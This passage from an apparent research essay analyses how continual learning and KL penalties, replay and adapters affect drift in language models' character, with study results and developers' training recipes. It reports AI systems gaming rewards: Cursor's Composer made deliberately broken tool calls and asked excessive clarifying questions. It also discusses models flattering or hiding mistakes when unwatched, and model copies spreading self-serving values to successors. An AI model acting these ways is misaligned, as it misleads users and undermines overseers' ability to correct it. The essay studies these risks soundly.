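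If a share q of a model's answers are ruthless, the nearest model without that behaviour is −ln(1 − q) nats away. In the ten-round example, this distance is 0.027 nats after the first round, 0.92 after the fifth and 5.4 after the tenth. Character training that could move the model at most 0.1 nats could remove the behaviour completely only while its share was below 9.5%. So Byrnes is right that a small correction can come too late, but this is also a reason to correct early and often, provided that someone can still detect the problem.

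Frequent correction also has to be as strong as the pressure from the tasks. In the example, each round of task training multiplies the odds of ruthless behaviour by 2.72. If character training then divides them by 2.46, it cancels most of the increase, but the odds still rise by about 10% a round, and the behaviour reaches 99.6% after 100 rounds instead of ten. A correction slightly stronger than the pressure would make the behaviour rarer every round, so a modest difference in strength could determine the outcome over enough rounds.

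The commenter's appeal to values and self-checking has a different problem, since a model could change its values by reflecting on them. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a sequence of LessWrong posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, discusses the possibility that an agent reinterprets its many values as special cases of a few simpler ones. A person might start with common-sense morality, for example, and end up a utilitarian. Such a change could lead someone to care about animals or, in an extreme case, to favour killing everyone to end suffering. An anchor that preserved the original values would prevent both, so a developer who wants a model to improve its ethics can't just make the anchor as strong as possible.

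### How much of the argument has evidence behind it

Experiments have examined some of Byrnes's premises, though on a much smaller scale than the sealed box. Evidence is mixed on whether learning requires weight updates. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that learned from a stream of scenarios and could attempt each only once. On one adversarial task, updating the weights transferred better to later scenarios and caused less forgetting than learning in context. Mirtaheri and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight updates added only a small gain once the model could keep records. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, but notes that one recent model, Kimi K2.5, keeps bringing up notes unrelated to the task.

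None of this tests whether a model could invent a new field. Byrnes has suggested a closer test, which would train a model on data with no trace of linear algebra and then give it textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that went beyond the textbooks, but nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it. One objection is that the model could write itself better and better explanations as it went along, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this well.

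The claim that learning needs some outside check has better support. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its own daily work, cites evidence that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, that models acting as judges have systematic biases, and that training on a model's own outputs can degrade it over generations. These findings weaken the case for self-checking as a way to protect character, but they don't establish Byrnes's further claim that the check must be an objective that makes the model ruthless. Human reviewers also provide outside feedback, and they can reject a successful strategy because it was dishonest. The sealed box would have no reviewers, which is one reason the thought experiment may apply less to a deployed product than to an AI that does research alone.

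Byrnes argues that language models still get most of their abilities from pretraining, based partly on work by Yue and colleagues. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training since such papers appeared. If so, dilution of the pretrained prior may already be under way, and the mostly decent behaviour of current models would suggest that some of the prior can survive it. The effect measured so far is narrowing, meaning that models lose unusual solutions. No published run combines hundreds of reference resets with regular tests of character.

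The most original premise, that character training stops working as a model moves away from human text, also seems to be the least tested. *PerMix-RLVR* found that training on automatically checked rewards makes models respond less to persona prompts. This gives Byrnes some support, because the character training he describes needs the model to respond to a description of good character. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that trait directions from early base checkpoints still worked after full post-training. An experiment could test the premise more directly by giving the same character training to checkpoints from one long reinforcement learning run and measuring whether the later ones learned less from it.

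The OpenAI team quickly repaired a misaligned GPT-4o that had been through only one narrow round of bad training. Nobody knows whether a repair would be as easy after a year of updates that each rewarded the same fault.

### Bounded and unbounded updates

The danger in Byrnes's argument comes from unlimited drift. Subramani and colleagues call an agent's updates unbounded if they can move it arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested before release, and bounded if they can't. They treat boundedness as a matter of degree, and separately ask whether people can read what the agent has learned.

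If a KL penalty's reference model is reset between rounds, small updates can add up without bound. A fixed budget for total KL would bound this drift, at least on the prompts where the developer measures it. Low-rank adapters limit the directions in which weights can change, but that limit is lost if the developer keeps merging them and starting new ones. One way to guarantee a bound on the weights is to restrict which values they can take. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) does this for models released in 4-bit form, a compressed format that stores each weight as one of 16 codes. Its method lets a model update its own weights repeatedly without changing the codes in the released file, and the paper includes a proof that training can't leave the permitted region. The aim is to keep earlier safety reviews and integration tests of that file valid.

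Limiting changes to the weights doesn't necessarily limit changes in behaviour, though. Distance in weight space predicted forgetting poorly in the earlier weight-averaging experiments, and a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix was enough to produce emergent misalignment.

Subramani and colleagues suggest, as an idea to explore, a bound that acts on outputs instead. A system would keep both the tested model and the continually learning one, add up the KL divergence between them as the learning model writes, and hand over to the tested model when the total passed a threshold. If training included this rule, the learning model might depart from the tested model only in the few places where its new knowledge mattered most. The bound would work after any number of updates, because the learning model would always be compared with the same tested model. However, the tested model would still have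 to be able to finish the job. The teacher that learned to stay silent in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues also shows that a model can use a small KL budget early and then continue in a pattern to which the original model assigns high probability.

For agents that update their weights without such a bound, the sequence raises the possibility of regular character training, perhaps a small amount every day before the new version goes live. It cites "Jackson et al. (2026)" for a similar protocol, apparently *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the Cursor post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that describes the five-hour release cycle. Before each release, Cursor tests the new version for regressions on its evaluation suites, including its own coding benchmark. The post doesn't describe character training, so Cursor's results don't show whether adding it to such a schedule would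 work.

The Cursor post provides some of the best evidence on what repeated updates can do to a deployed model. Part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, with no penalty for code it didn't write. The model learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are sometimes the right response, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if they hadn't intervened. As in the ten-round example, a small but consistent advantage kept adding up. Composer also learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system originally discarded those examples instead of giving them a bad score.

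Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tasks, because users who want working code will notice when they don't get it. That argument is reasonable for faults that annoy users, but much less reassuring for faults that users like, such as flattery, or can't see, such as a vulnerability in code that otherwise works. Cursor could also measure the share of responses that contained edits, but there is no similarly simple way to measure honesty or kindness.

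Character training before each release could have the same weakness. The developer would need tests that still detect a bad character after many updates, and the training would need to target the right faults. In an ICML talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warned that many alignment techniques assume a single static base model and don't suit models that keep changing. Similarly, Subramani and colleagues point out that testers can give an agent artificial memories before release, but would struggle to imitate the chain of causes and effects that months of real work would produce.

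Subramani and colleagues also cite an argument by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for why some changes might accumulate instead of cancelling out. If several copies of a model share memories or weight updates, and one of them comes to value long-term influence, that copy has a motive to pass its values on to future copies. A copy that prefers short sentences has no such motive. Values that favour long-term influence could therefore persist and spread more than others, even if they arise rarely, and Mallen considers most of them dangerous.

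The strength of this effect would depend on whether a model can influence what its successors learn. A copy that writes to a shared memory can do so directly. In a system like Cursor's, where the reward comes from users' reactions, a model would have to act on its values in ways that users rewarded or at least didn't punish. A fixed reference would weaken the effect by pulling every new version back towards a model from before the values appeared. If the reference were often reset to a newer version, it could come to include those values, and the penalty would then help preserve them.

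## What do anchors cost in capability?

An anchor that keeps a model close to an earlier version can also stop it from learning something useful. Replay sometimes improves the new skill instead, while small adapters often learn less than full fine-tuning. Developers disagree more about KL penalties, which some think hold back reasoning and others find necessary for training to succeed.

### Removing the penalty to improve reasoning

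The best-known argument for removing the KL penalty comes from *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), a reinforcement learning recipe for models that reason at length. Yu and colleagues considered the penalty unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. In training on human preferences, by contrast, developers want to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far. The model that Yu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-32B without the penalty scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They also changed several other parts of the algorithm, so this score doesn't show how much a penalty would have reduced performance.

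Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty directly in *APO*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, on 20,000 questions with automatically checked answers. MathVista and MathVerse test mathematical reasoning about pictures.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| No KL penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| Constant KL penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
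| KL penalty weakened on hard questions | 66.1 | 40.1 |

The constant penalty removed more than half of the gain on MathVista and about a third of the gain on MathVerse. The paper gives no value for β, so a developer can't tell from this result how strong a penalty is too strong.

The benefit of removing the penalty also depended on when training stopped. Without the penalty, the model's MathVista score rose quickly and later fell, while the model with it improved slowly and steadily. The model without the penalty also did worse on general tests of image understanding. Hong and colleagues attribute both problems to forgetting.

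Their solution was to keep the penalty but weaken it for correct answers to hard questions, where the reference model is least useful as a guide. If a share d of the sampled answers to a question is wrong, they multiply β for the correct ones by

1 − e^(e(d − 1))

With eight answers per question, a correct answer gets 29% of the usual penalty if it is the only one and 74% if it is one of four. This version scored higher than training without a penalty. But the researchers compared three formulas on MathVista, and the other two peaked at 63.5 and 64.6, so part of this version's lead may come from choosing the best of three on the same test.

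### When training collapses without it

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that they needed the penalty. They trained Qwen2-VL models with low-rank adapters to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. Their plot of the reward for correctly formatted answers shows that training collapsed with β at zero but remained stable with β at only 0.0001. With the latter setting, their best 2-billion-parameter model improved from 23.3 to 35.4 on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 32.2 to 40.7. They report no test score for the run without a penalty.

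It is surprising that such a weak penalty makes a difference. One possible reason is that when every answer is malformed and scores zero, GRPO learns nothing from the reward, so only the penalty changes the weights. The Adam optimiser could then turn the penalty's tiny gradients into steps of nearly normal size. The only explanation Liao and colleagues suggest is that their spatial problems may be unusual.

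In other experiments, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that removing a KL penalty with β = 0.05 barely changed how much their models learned on most tasks. Models have also made large gains under a lighter penalty. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with β = 0.001 and raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 41.5% to 53.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 53.0% to 69.1% for Qwen3-4B. These results don't show what the models would have scored without a penalty, but they make it unlikely that one this weak is a serious obstacle to learning.

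### Accuracy against variety

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied the trade-off in a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes between pairs of points on a 100-point network, first on example routes and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise. Training covered about a fifth of the pairs that had a route between them, and they tested the model on the rest.

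Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but eventually gave only one route for each. As it lost variety in its routes, its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. With a penalty, it kept finding several routes for each pair, but its training accuracy never reached 100%. Stronger penalties preserved more variety but limited the model to lower accuracy.

The model kept losing variety even after all its answers were correct. Suppose two valid routes are equally likely, and a batch of ten answers happens to contain six of one and four of the other. The simple algorithm in this study reinforces every correct answer, so the first route becomes more likely and will probably be more common in the next batch too. Only a penalty would pull the two routes back towards their original shares. This should be less of a problem with GRPO, because it stops learning from a question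 once every answer is correct.

Wang, Shen and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps when the starting model is already capable but hinders learning when that model is weak. The penalty stops valid steps from disappearing, but it also limits how common a step can become if the starting model rarely takes it. This could help explain why studies of language models disagree. However, the experiment measured lost variety and did not test whether the model forgot an earlier task.

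### The ceiling set by an imperfect reference

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how much accuracy a KL penalty costs if training reaches its optimum. Let p be the reference model's success rate and z the new model's. As before, π₀⁺ is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Let π₀⁻ be the same model restricted to incorrect ones, and define π⁺ and π⁻ in the same way for the new model. The forward KL then splits into three parts:

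KL(π₀‖π) = [p ln(p/z) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − z))] + p KL(π₀⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − p) KL(π₀⁻‖π⁻)

The first part, in square brackets, penalises any change in the success rate, including an improvement. The second penalises changes in the mix of correct answers, and the third changes in the mix of wrong ones. Only the second part helps keep the variety of good solutions.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best success rate under a forward KL penalty is

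z = [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)] / 2

For reverse KL, it is p / (p + (1 − p) e^(−1/β)), the formula given earlier for a behaviour with a reward advantage of 1. Both are below 100% whenever the reference model makes mistakes. Forward KL grows without limit as the new model's wrong answers disappear. Reverse KL stays finite, but removing the last few wrong answers adds more to the penalty than to the reward. With β at 0.1, the ceilings are as follows:

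| Reference model's success rate | Ceiling, reverse KL | Ceiling, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.99% | 95.2% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 91.1% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.01% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 90.0% |

Reverse KL barely limits a skill that the reference model sometimes shows, but it can nearly rule out one that the reference model almost never shows. At β = 0.001, the forward ceiling is at least 99.9% in every row and the reverse ceiling is practically 100%. The gap always exists, but it is negligible at the penalty strengths many developers use. When a light penalty does reduce scores, it probably does so by slowing the model's progress towards the ceiling.

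### Preserving only the mix of correct answers

The same paper proposes correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), which keeps only KL(π₀⁺‖π⁺) as the penalty. The reference model in the earlier example writes 7.5% patient correct proofs, 2.5% curt correct proofs and 90% wrong ones. A new model that writes 75% patient and 25% curt proofs, all correct, has a CoKL penalty of zero. Its reverse KL from the reference is 2.3 nats, and its forward KL is infinite. CoKL therefore doesn't penalize the model for becoming always right, as long as the ratio of patient to curt correct proofs stays the same.

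To apply it, the researchers sample eight answers per problem from the reference model and discard problems where none is correct. During training, the new model also answers each remaining problem eight times. The CoKL update makes the reference model's correct answers more likely and the new model's correct answers less likely. On average, the two effects cancel when both models have the same mix of correct answers.

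The researchers first trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and then on general chat, using a reward model to score the replies. The reference was the model after the mathematics training. They applied the penalties only to mathematics problems, so each penalty also worked as replay. In the table, mathematics is the average percentage on three tests, and chat is the reward model's average score, which can be negative.

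| Training on chat | 0.6B, maths | 0.6B, chat | 1.7B, maths | 1.7B, chat | 4B, maths | 4B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.001 | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Replay of correct reference answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
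| CoKL, β = 1 | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical ability. This is much more forgetting than reinforcement learning caused in *RL's Razor*, so on-policy training doesn't always keep a model close enough to its starting point to protect old skills. CoKL preserved most of the smallest model's mathematical ability, and all three CoKL models did at least as well on chat as the models trained without a penalty.

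Most of this benefit probably came from replaying correct answers. Compared with only training on the reference model's correct answers, CoKL improved the chat score by 5.1 points in the smallest model, 1.4 in the middle one and 0.2 in the largest, and it hardly changed the mathematics scores. The researchers acknowledge that the differences between methods shrink when there is less forgetting to prevent. Reverse KL did badly in the largest model, but the researchers had chosen its strength on the middle model, where the smallest of the three values they tried worked best.

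The same reward model provided both the training reward and the chat scores, so some of the gains could come from over-optimisation. When GPT-5.6 Sol rated a sample of replies without seeing the scores, it agreed with the reward model in 75% of comparisons that weren't ties.

These experiments also don't test whether removing the ceiling helps. The theory concerns a penalty and a reward on the same prompts, but here the penalty applied to mathematics prompts and the reward to chat prompts. The researchers did test the theory in a small simulation with 200 possible actions, of which 12 were correct in each situation. When they compared methods at about 96% accuracy, CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use than the other penalties.

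CoKL protects old skills imperfectly because it ignores the success rate. If a model's success rate in mathematics fell from 60% to 1%, the penalty would still be zero as long as the mix of its correct answers stayed the same. In practice, when none of the new model's eight answers in a group is correct, the update makes the reference model's correct answers more likely. This happened for 16% of groups in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. Adding a term that directly resisted a fall in the success rate did not consistently improve mathematics scores, and chat scores fell.

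### What correct answers leave out

CoKL can preserve some of a model's style. If the reference model writes most of its correct proofs patiently, CoKL encourages the new model to do the same. But a model's character also includes how it behaves when it fails, and CoKL doesn't constrain the mix of wrong answers. Suppose the reference model admits that it is stuck in 80% of its failed attempts and bluffs in the rest. A new model could bluff every time it failed without any CoKL penalty. If the reward also treats all wrong answers alike, nothing in the objective would discourage this change.

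Much of an assistant's character also appears in conversations that have no correct answer, such as comforting someone after a death. For these, the researchers suggest counting any reply above a chosen score as correct. This would preserve variety only among replies the scorer approves of, so an unfamiliar but kind reply might get no protection. An ordinary KL penalty on the same conversations would preserve some of the reference model's mistakes, but it would also protect honest failures and unusual replies. CoKL is therefore better suited to preserving a variety of solutions than to preserving the whole pretrained prior.

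### Memory and computing time

A reference model takes up memory throughout training, but less than the model being trained. Developers commonly store the frozen copy in a 16-bit format, which takes 2 bytes per parameter. Training with Adam often takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the reference would add 140 gigabytes to the roughly 1,120 gigabytes used for training, an increase of one-eighth, before counting the memory needed to process the text. Training a separate low-rank adapter avoids the need to store this second copy.

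The reference model also has to process every answer to calculate its probabilities, but it doesn't generate answers or compute gradients. By a common rule of thumb, computing gradients takes twice as much arithmetic as processing the text once, so the reference adds about a third to the arithmetic of each training pass. Generating the answers often takes longer than training on them. When Han, Krishnan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps, generation took 33 GPU hours and updates took 15.

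Their own method gives a rough idea of the extra time a reference model takes, because it also makes the model process every answer once more. Updates took 15.20 GPU hours with the method and 15.13 without it. The method also shortened the answers, which hides part of the extra time, but the comparison suggests that a reference model slows training only a little when its penalty applies to answers that have already been generated.

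Protecting old tasks takes longer if the model also has to generate answers to old problems. In the CoKL experiments, the first training step of the smallest model took 205 seconds without a penalty and between 293 and 323 seconds with one, an increase of 43% to 58%. That increase is substantial if training runs continuously. Most of it probably comes from the added mathematics problems, which had longer answers than the chat prompts.

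### When the cost is large, small or negative

A developer can use the reference model's success rate, p, to estimate how much a reverse KL penalty will reduce capability. A model that always succeeds must move at least −ln p nats from the reference, so the penalty takes at least β ln(1/p) from a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, this is 0.23 if the reference succeeds in one attempt out of ten and 1.38 if it succeeds in one out of a million. The second penalty exceeds the reward, so mastering the task isn't worthwhile. With β = 0.001, the second figure falls to 0.014. A large loss of capability at the end of training therefore requires a strong penalty and a skill that the reference model almost never shows. Losses during training can be larger than this estimate, since a model may stop well before it reaches the optimum.

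A KL penalty can also improve capability. It prevented collapse for Liao and colleagues, and limited over-optimisation of a flawed reward for Laidlaw and colleagues. A developer who trains on reliable automatic checks has less need of protection against a flawed reward, and may notice only that the penalty slows learning. A developer who tests only the new task will also miss any benefit to old skills.

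A KL penalty toward a fixed reference is likely to restrict a model more as it learns skills further from anything the original model could do. A penalty that barely limits learning in the first month could therefore block useful learning a year later, even if the developer never changes β.

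## Would competition lead developers to loosen the anchors?

A developer who keeps a tight anchor may find that a rival's model learns faster without one. A fixed anchor also tends to hold a model back more as the model learns more, so the temptation to loosen it would grow. Developers' current training methods give some idea of how they would respond, although only some developers publish the details.

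### What the published recipes contain

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, states that the developers removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". They did this in the reinforcement learning stage that teaches reasoning, before training the model as an agent and as a general assistant.

Training for one objective after another can gradually wear away earlier skills, so Z.ai added a final stage to recover them. Checkpoints from the end of earlier stages act as teachers. The model answers prompts from the teachers' own training, and each token it writes earns, in place of the usual reward,

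ln [π_teacher(token) / π(token)]

In the earlier example with "Sorry" and "Right", if the reference model were the teacher, "Sorry" would get a reward of ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.59 and "Right" would get ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61. The average over the new model's own outputs is −0.368, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Z.ai therefore removed the anchor while the model was learning to reason, then applied a similar one with no task reward opposing it. But the teachers had all been through post-training, so they could restore only as much of the pretrained prior as they still had.

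DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, kept a KL penalty. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the best strength varies by subject, and a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics. Cursor also kept a KL penalty for its coding model, but the passage describing it in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't give the penalty's strength or name the reference model.

DeepSeek and Cursor both worked on estimating the penalty. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's. Two common estimates of the KL are r − ln r − 1 and −ln r, and both average out to the true value. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.001, r is 500, so the first estimate is about 493 and the second about −6. A model that has drifted far will occasionally generate such tokens, which makes the first estimate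 erratic. DeepSeek corrected the first estimate to account for the answers coming from a slightly older version of the model, while Cursor switched to the second. A continually learning model would most need a reliable estimate after it had drifted far.

Cursor also changed the prior before any reinforcement learning. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, and continued pretraining it on mostly code. In a test on a smaller model, checkpoints that were better at predicting Cursor's codebase also got higher rewards in later reinforcement learning. A company that sells a coding tool therefore has a reason to move its model away from general human writing.

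*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different use of KL divergence. DeepSeek trained specialists in separate subjects, using reinforcement learning settings close to its earlier ones. It then trained a single model on its own outputs to match more than ten of these specialists, by minimising

Σ wᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ)

where πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ its weight. Suppose two specialists with equal weight cover the same prompt. One gives a patient answer half the time and the other does so once in 10,000 times. The sum is smallest when the new model's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the specialists', which makes patient answers about 1% of the total. A plain average would give 25%. If one specialist has lost a habit, merging can therefore nearly remove it, at least where subjects overlap. DeepSeek expects each prompt to draw mainly on the relevant expert, which would limit the problem.

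DeepSeek calculated these divergences over the whole vocabulary because the estimate from sampled tokens, which takes less compute, was noisy and often made training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the engineering this required, such as loading each teacher's weights only on demand and storing the output of its last layer. So at least one developer was willing to do extra engineering for an accurate KL when it made the final model better.

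Some recipes limit how much each update changes the model but not the total change. GLM-5's reasoning stage used clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability more than 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. Developers keep replacing that copy, so the effect is like constantly resetting the reference. Even if no update raised a token's probability by more than 28%, 54 updates could take it from one in a million to more than one in two.

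These recipes come from only a few companies, and much less is public about the leading closed models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that developers disclose little even about how often they update these models. Transformer reports that Google lets customers adapt the finished Gemini model with low-rank adapters. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic probably use similar tools. Google may train Gemini itself quite differently.

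### Products that already learn from their users

Cursor has published accounts of two products whose model weights it updates in response to users. For Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer unwanted ones.

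The gains for Composer, the coding agent, were smaller. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Real-time training raised the share of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and made the model respond 10.3% faster.

Their post describes tests for regressions before each release but doesn't mention a KL penalty, replay or adapters. The post is short, and Composer 2's main training used a KL penalty, so the live training may use one too. Cursor also has a practical reason to train on data from the current model. Jackson and colleagues expect training on data from older versions to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. On-policy data also tends to reduce forgetting, so the commercially sensible choice helps protect old skills.

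Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work. If 100 customers each had their own continually learning model, the models could drift in different directions. After a few months, a developer would learn little about any of them by testing the original, and would have to repeat its checks 100 times.

### Why a rival might loosen the anchor

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explains why live experience could become so valuable. AI companies currently train models on huge numbers of tasks that a computer can check. Patel argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Programming tasks suit this because a developer can copy a code repository as often as necessary. Ordering from Amazon is just as easy to check,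 but Amazon would block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. Developers can get round this by building imitation websites.

No such imitation exists for founding a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. An attempt takes months or years, and nobody can repeat it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Patel concludes that models will have to learn these skills from limited experience of the real world. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to running models for users, and he considers it a waste that the models learn nothing from that work.

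If Patel is right, a company that learned from its deployed models would have data that its rivals couldn't buy or simulate. A better product would attract more users, who would provide more data. The company's models would also be learning skills that the original model rarely showed, and a strong KL penalty towards the original hinders learning most for such skills. The anchor would therefore hinder the learning that gave the company its lead.

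Several people in the industry share at least part of this view. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Their companies would benefit from a solution, so their predictions are better evidence of what those companies want than of what will happen.

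Subramani and colleagues consider how this pressure could affect a model's values and a company's decisions about release. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour and add others that teach good values, but after release the model would learn from whatever work users gave it. They describe this as another stage of post-training, with the objective of doing the assigned job well. They compare it to how jobs change people. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about their time, and someone in sales may become more manipulative.

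In a 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The task rewards both human-like language and deception, so an anchor that only checked whether the text still looked human would give the agent a good score.

They think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public agents with unbounded, unreadable updates, especially if agents with bounded, readable updates can automate most office work. But they expect people to release open-weight agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread. If those agents were much more capable, companies that would otherwise keep tighter limits might loosen them.

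They also describe a less public route. Research in mathematics or medicine might need agents with unbounded updates even if office work didn't. A company could then use such an agent internally, give a few trusted partners access, and test frequent snapshots before selling them to everyone else. They are unsure how likely this is. It would keep the least constrained models away from most users, but those models would be doing the company's hardest research, and outsiders would have little chance to notice if the models' character changed.

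This argument depends on unbounded learners being much more capable than bounded ones, and nobody has measured such a gap. The experiments with clear results covered short streams of tasks, where weight updates added little to what a model could do with written records. They don't rule out a large gap, because Patel's examples take months or years.

### Why developers might keep it

Developers also have selfish reasons to use anchors. One is that customers notice forgetting. A coding agent that improved at database queries but stopped following instructions would lose users. Z.ai's final training stage shows that a company can remove one anchor for speed and still find another worth adding.

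Replay may spare developers from having to choose between preserving earlier knowledge and improving performance. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared replay with a KL penalty during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The replay runs mixed in data from midtraining, the stage just before post-training, in five proportions. The KL runs used three penalty strengths and no midtraining data. Replay reduced the loss on held-out midtraining text below the starting model's level, without the large drop in mathematical performance that came with the KL penalty. No KL setting matched replay's combination of good mathematics, low loss and high scores on tests of science and general knowledge. These results are also evidence that replay can work alongside reinforcement learning, at least on mathematics.

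Unstable training also wastes compute, because a run that collapses loses the progress made since the last good checkpoint. If a product updates several times a day, the damage could reach users within hours. A light KL penalty or a frozen component can reduce these risks with few drawbacks. For instance, Z.ai froze the part of GLM-5 that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to, to speed up reinforcement learning and keep that part stable.

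Many customers may never need their supplier to change the weights, a view Patel sets out before arguing against it. Employers often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, but a long enough context window could hold six months of experience. Nathan Lambert has called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" and expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI could transform the world even if models never learned continually.

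Written memory also lets an assistant use business data that customers may not allow in training. A law firm might let an assistant keep notes on its cases in a private folder but refuse to let the supplier train a shared model on those notes. The firm can read or delete the notes, and can load them into a new model without retraining it.

Patel answers that storing everything in context can't continue indefinitely, because the stored data keeps growing as the model learns from more users. He also suspects that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. Google's Titans design is a possible compromise. According to Transformer, a small memory module updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen.

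So competition should favour anchors that prevent collapse, preserve skills customers test, or help the model learn. It gives developers much less reason to keep an anchor whose only benefit is preserving honesty in situations customers never see.

Some human qualities have commercial value. The GLM-5 developers noticed that a model trained purely on model-generated text tends to become wordy and formulaic, so they used answers written by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors". They also trained GLM-5 to be empathetic and to write more like a person. This is one of the few published recipes designed to preserve human language for its own sake, and users would probably like the result. But an empathetic model can also flatter users, and a model that writes naturally can still mislead them.

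Cursor also corrected Composer 2 for habits that programmers would notice. During reinforcement learning, the model started leaving long reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal when other tools were available. Cursor adds rewards to correct such habits when they appear. It also tests how the model handles ambiguous requests, instructions and interruptions, whether it edits code when it should only answer a question, and how good its code is. A model could do well on all of these tests and still hide a mistake when it expected nobody to check.

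Suppose a company tries two KL coefficients and keeps whichever version gets fewer dissatisfied replies. If the lower coefficient makes the model better at coding and slightly more flattering, both changes will probably reduce dissatisfied replies, and the test can't separate their effects. The company could then favor flattery without anyone deciding that honesty doesn't matter, and the same small bias could recur every time it tunes the coefficient.

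### Rules for models that keep changing

A rule that applied to every developer could reduce the advantage of loosening an anchor. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current approaches, including the EU AI Act, the UK's approach and US executive orders, assume a clear line between developing a system and deploying it, which continual updating would blur.

The EU AI Act partly addresses this. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. How far such a system can drift without a new assessment therefore depends partly on how broadly the provider described the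 changes in advance. These provisions apply only to high-risk uses, so they don't cover every chatbot or coding agent.

The Oxford group suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A model that moved too far would automatically need a new evaluation. This is close to a KL budget set by a regulator. Like a KL budget, it would have to compare each release with the tested version instead of the previous release, and use more than a single average over ordinary prompts.

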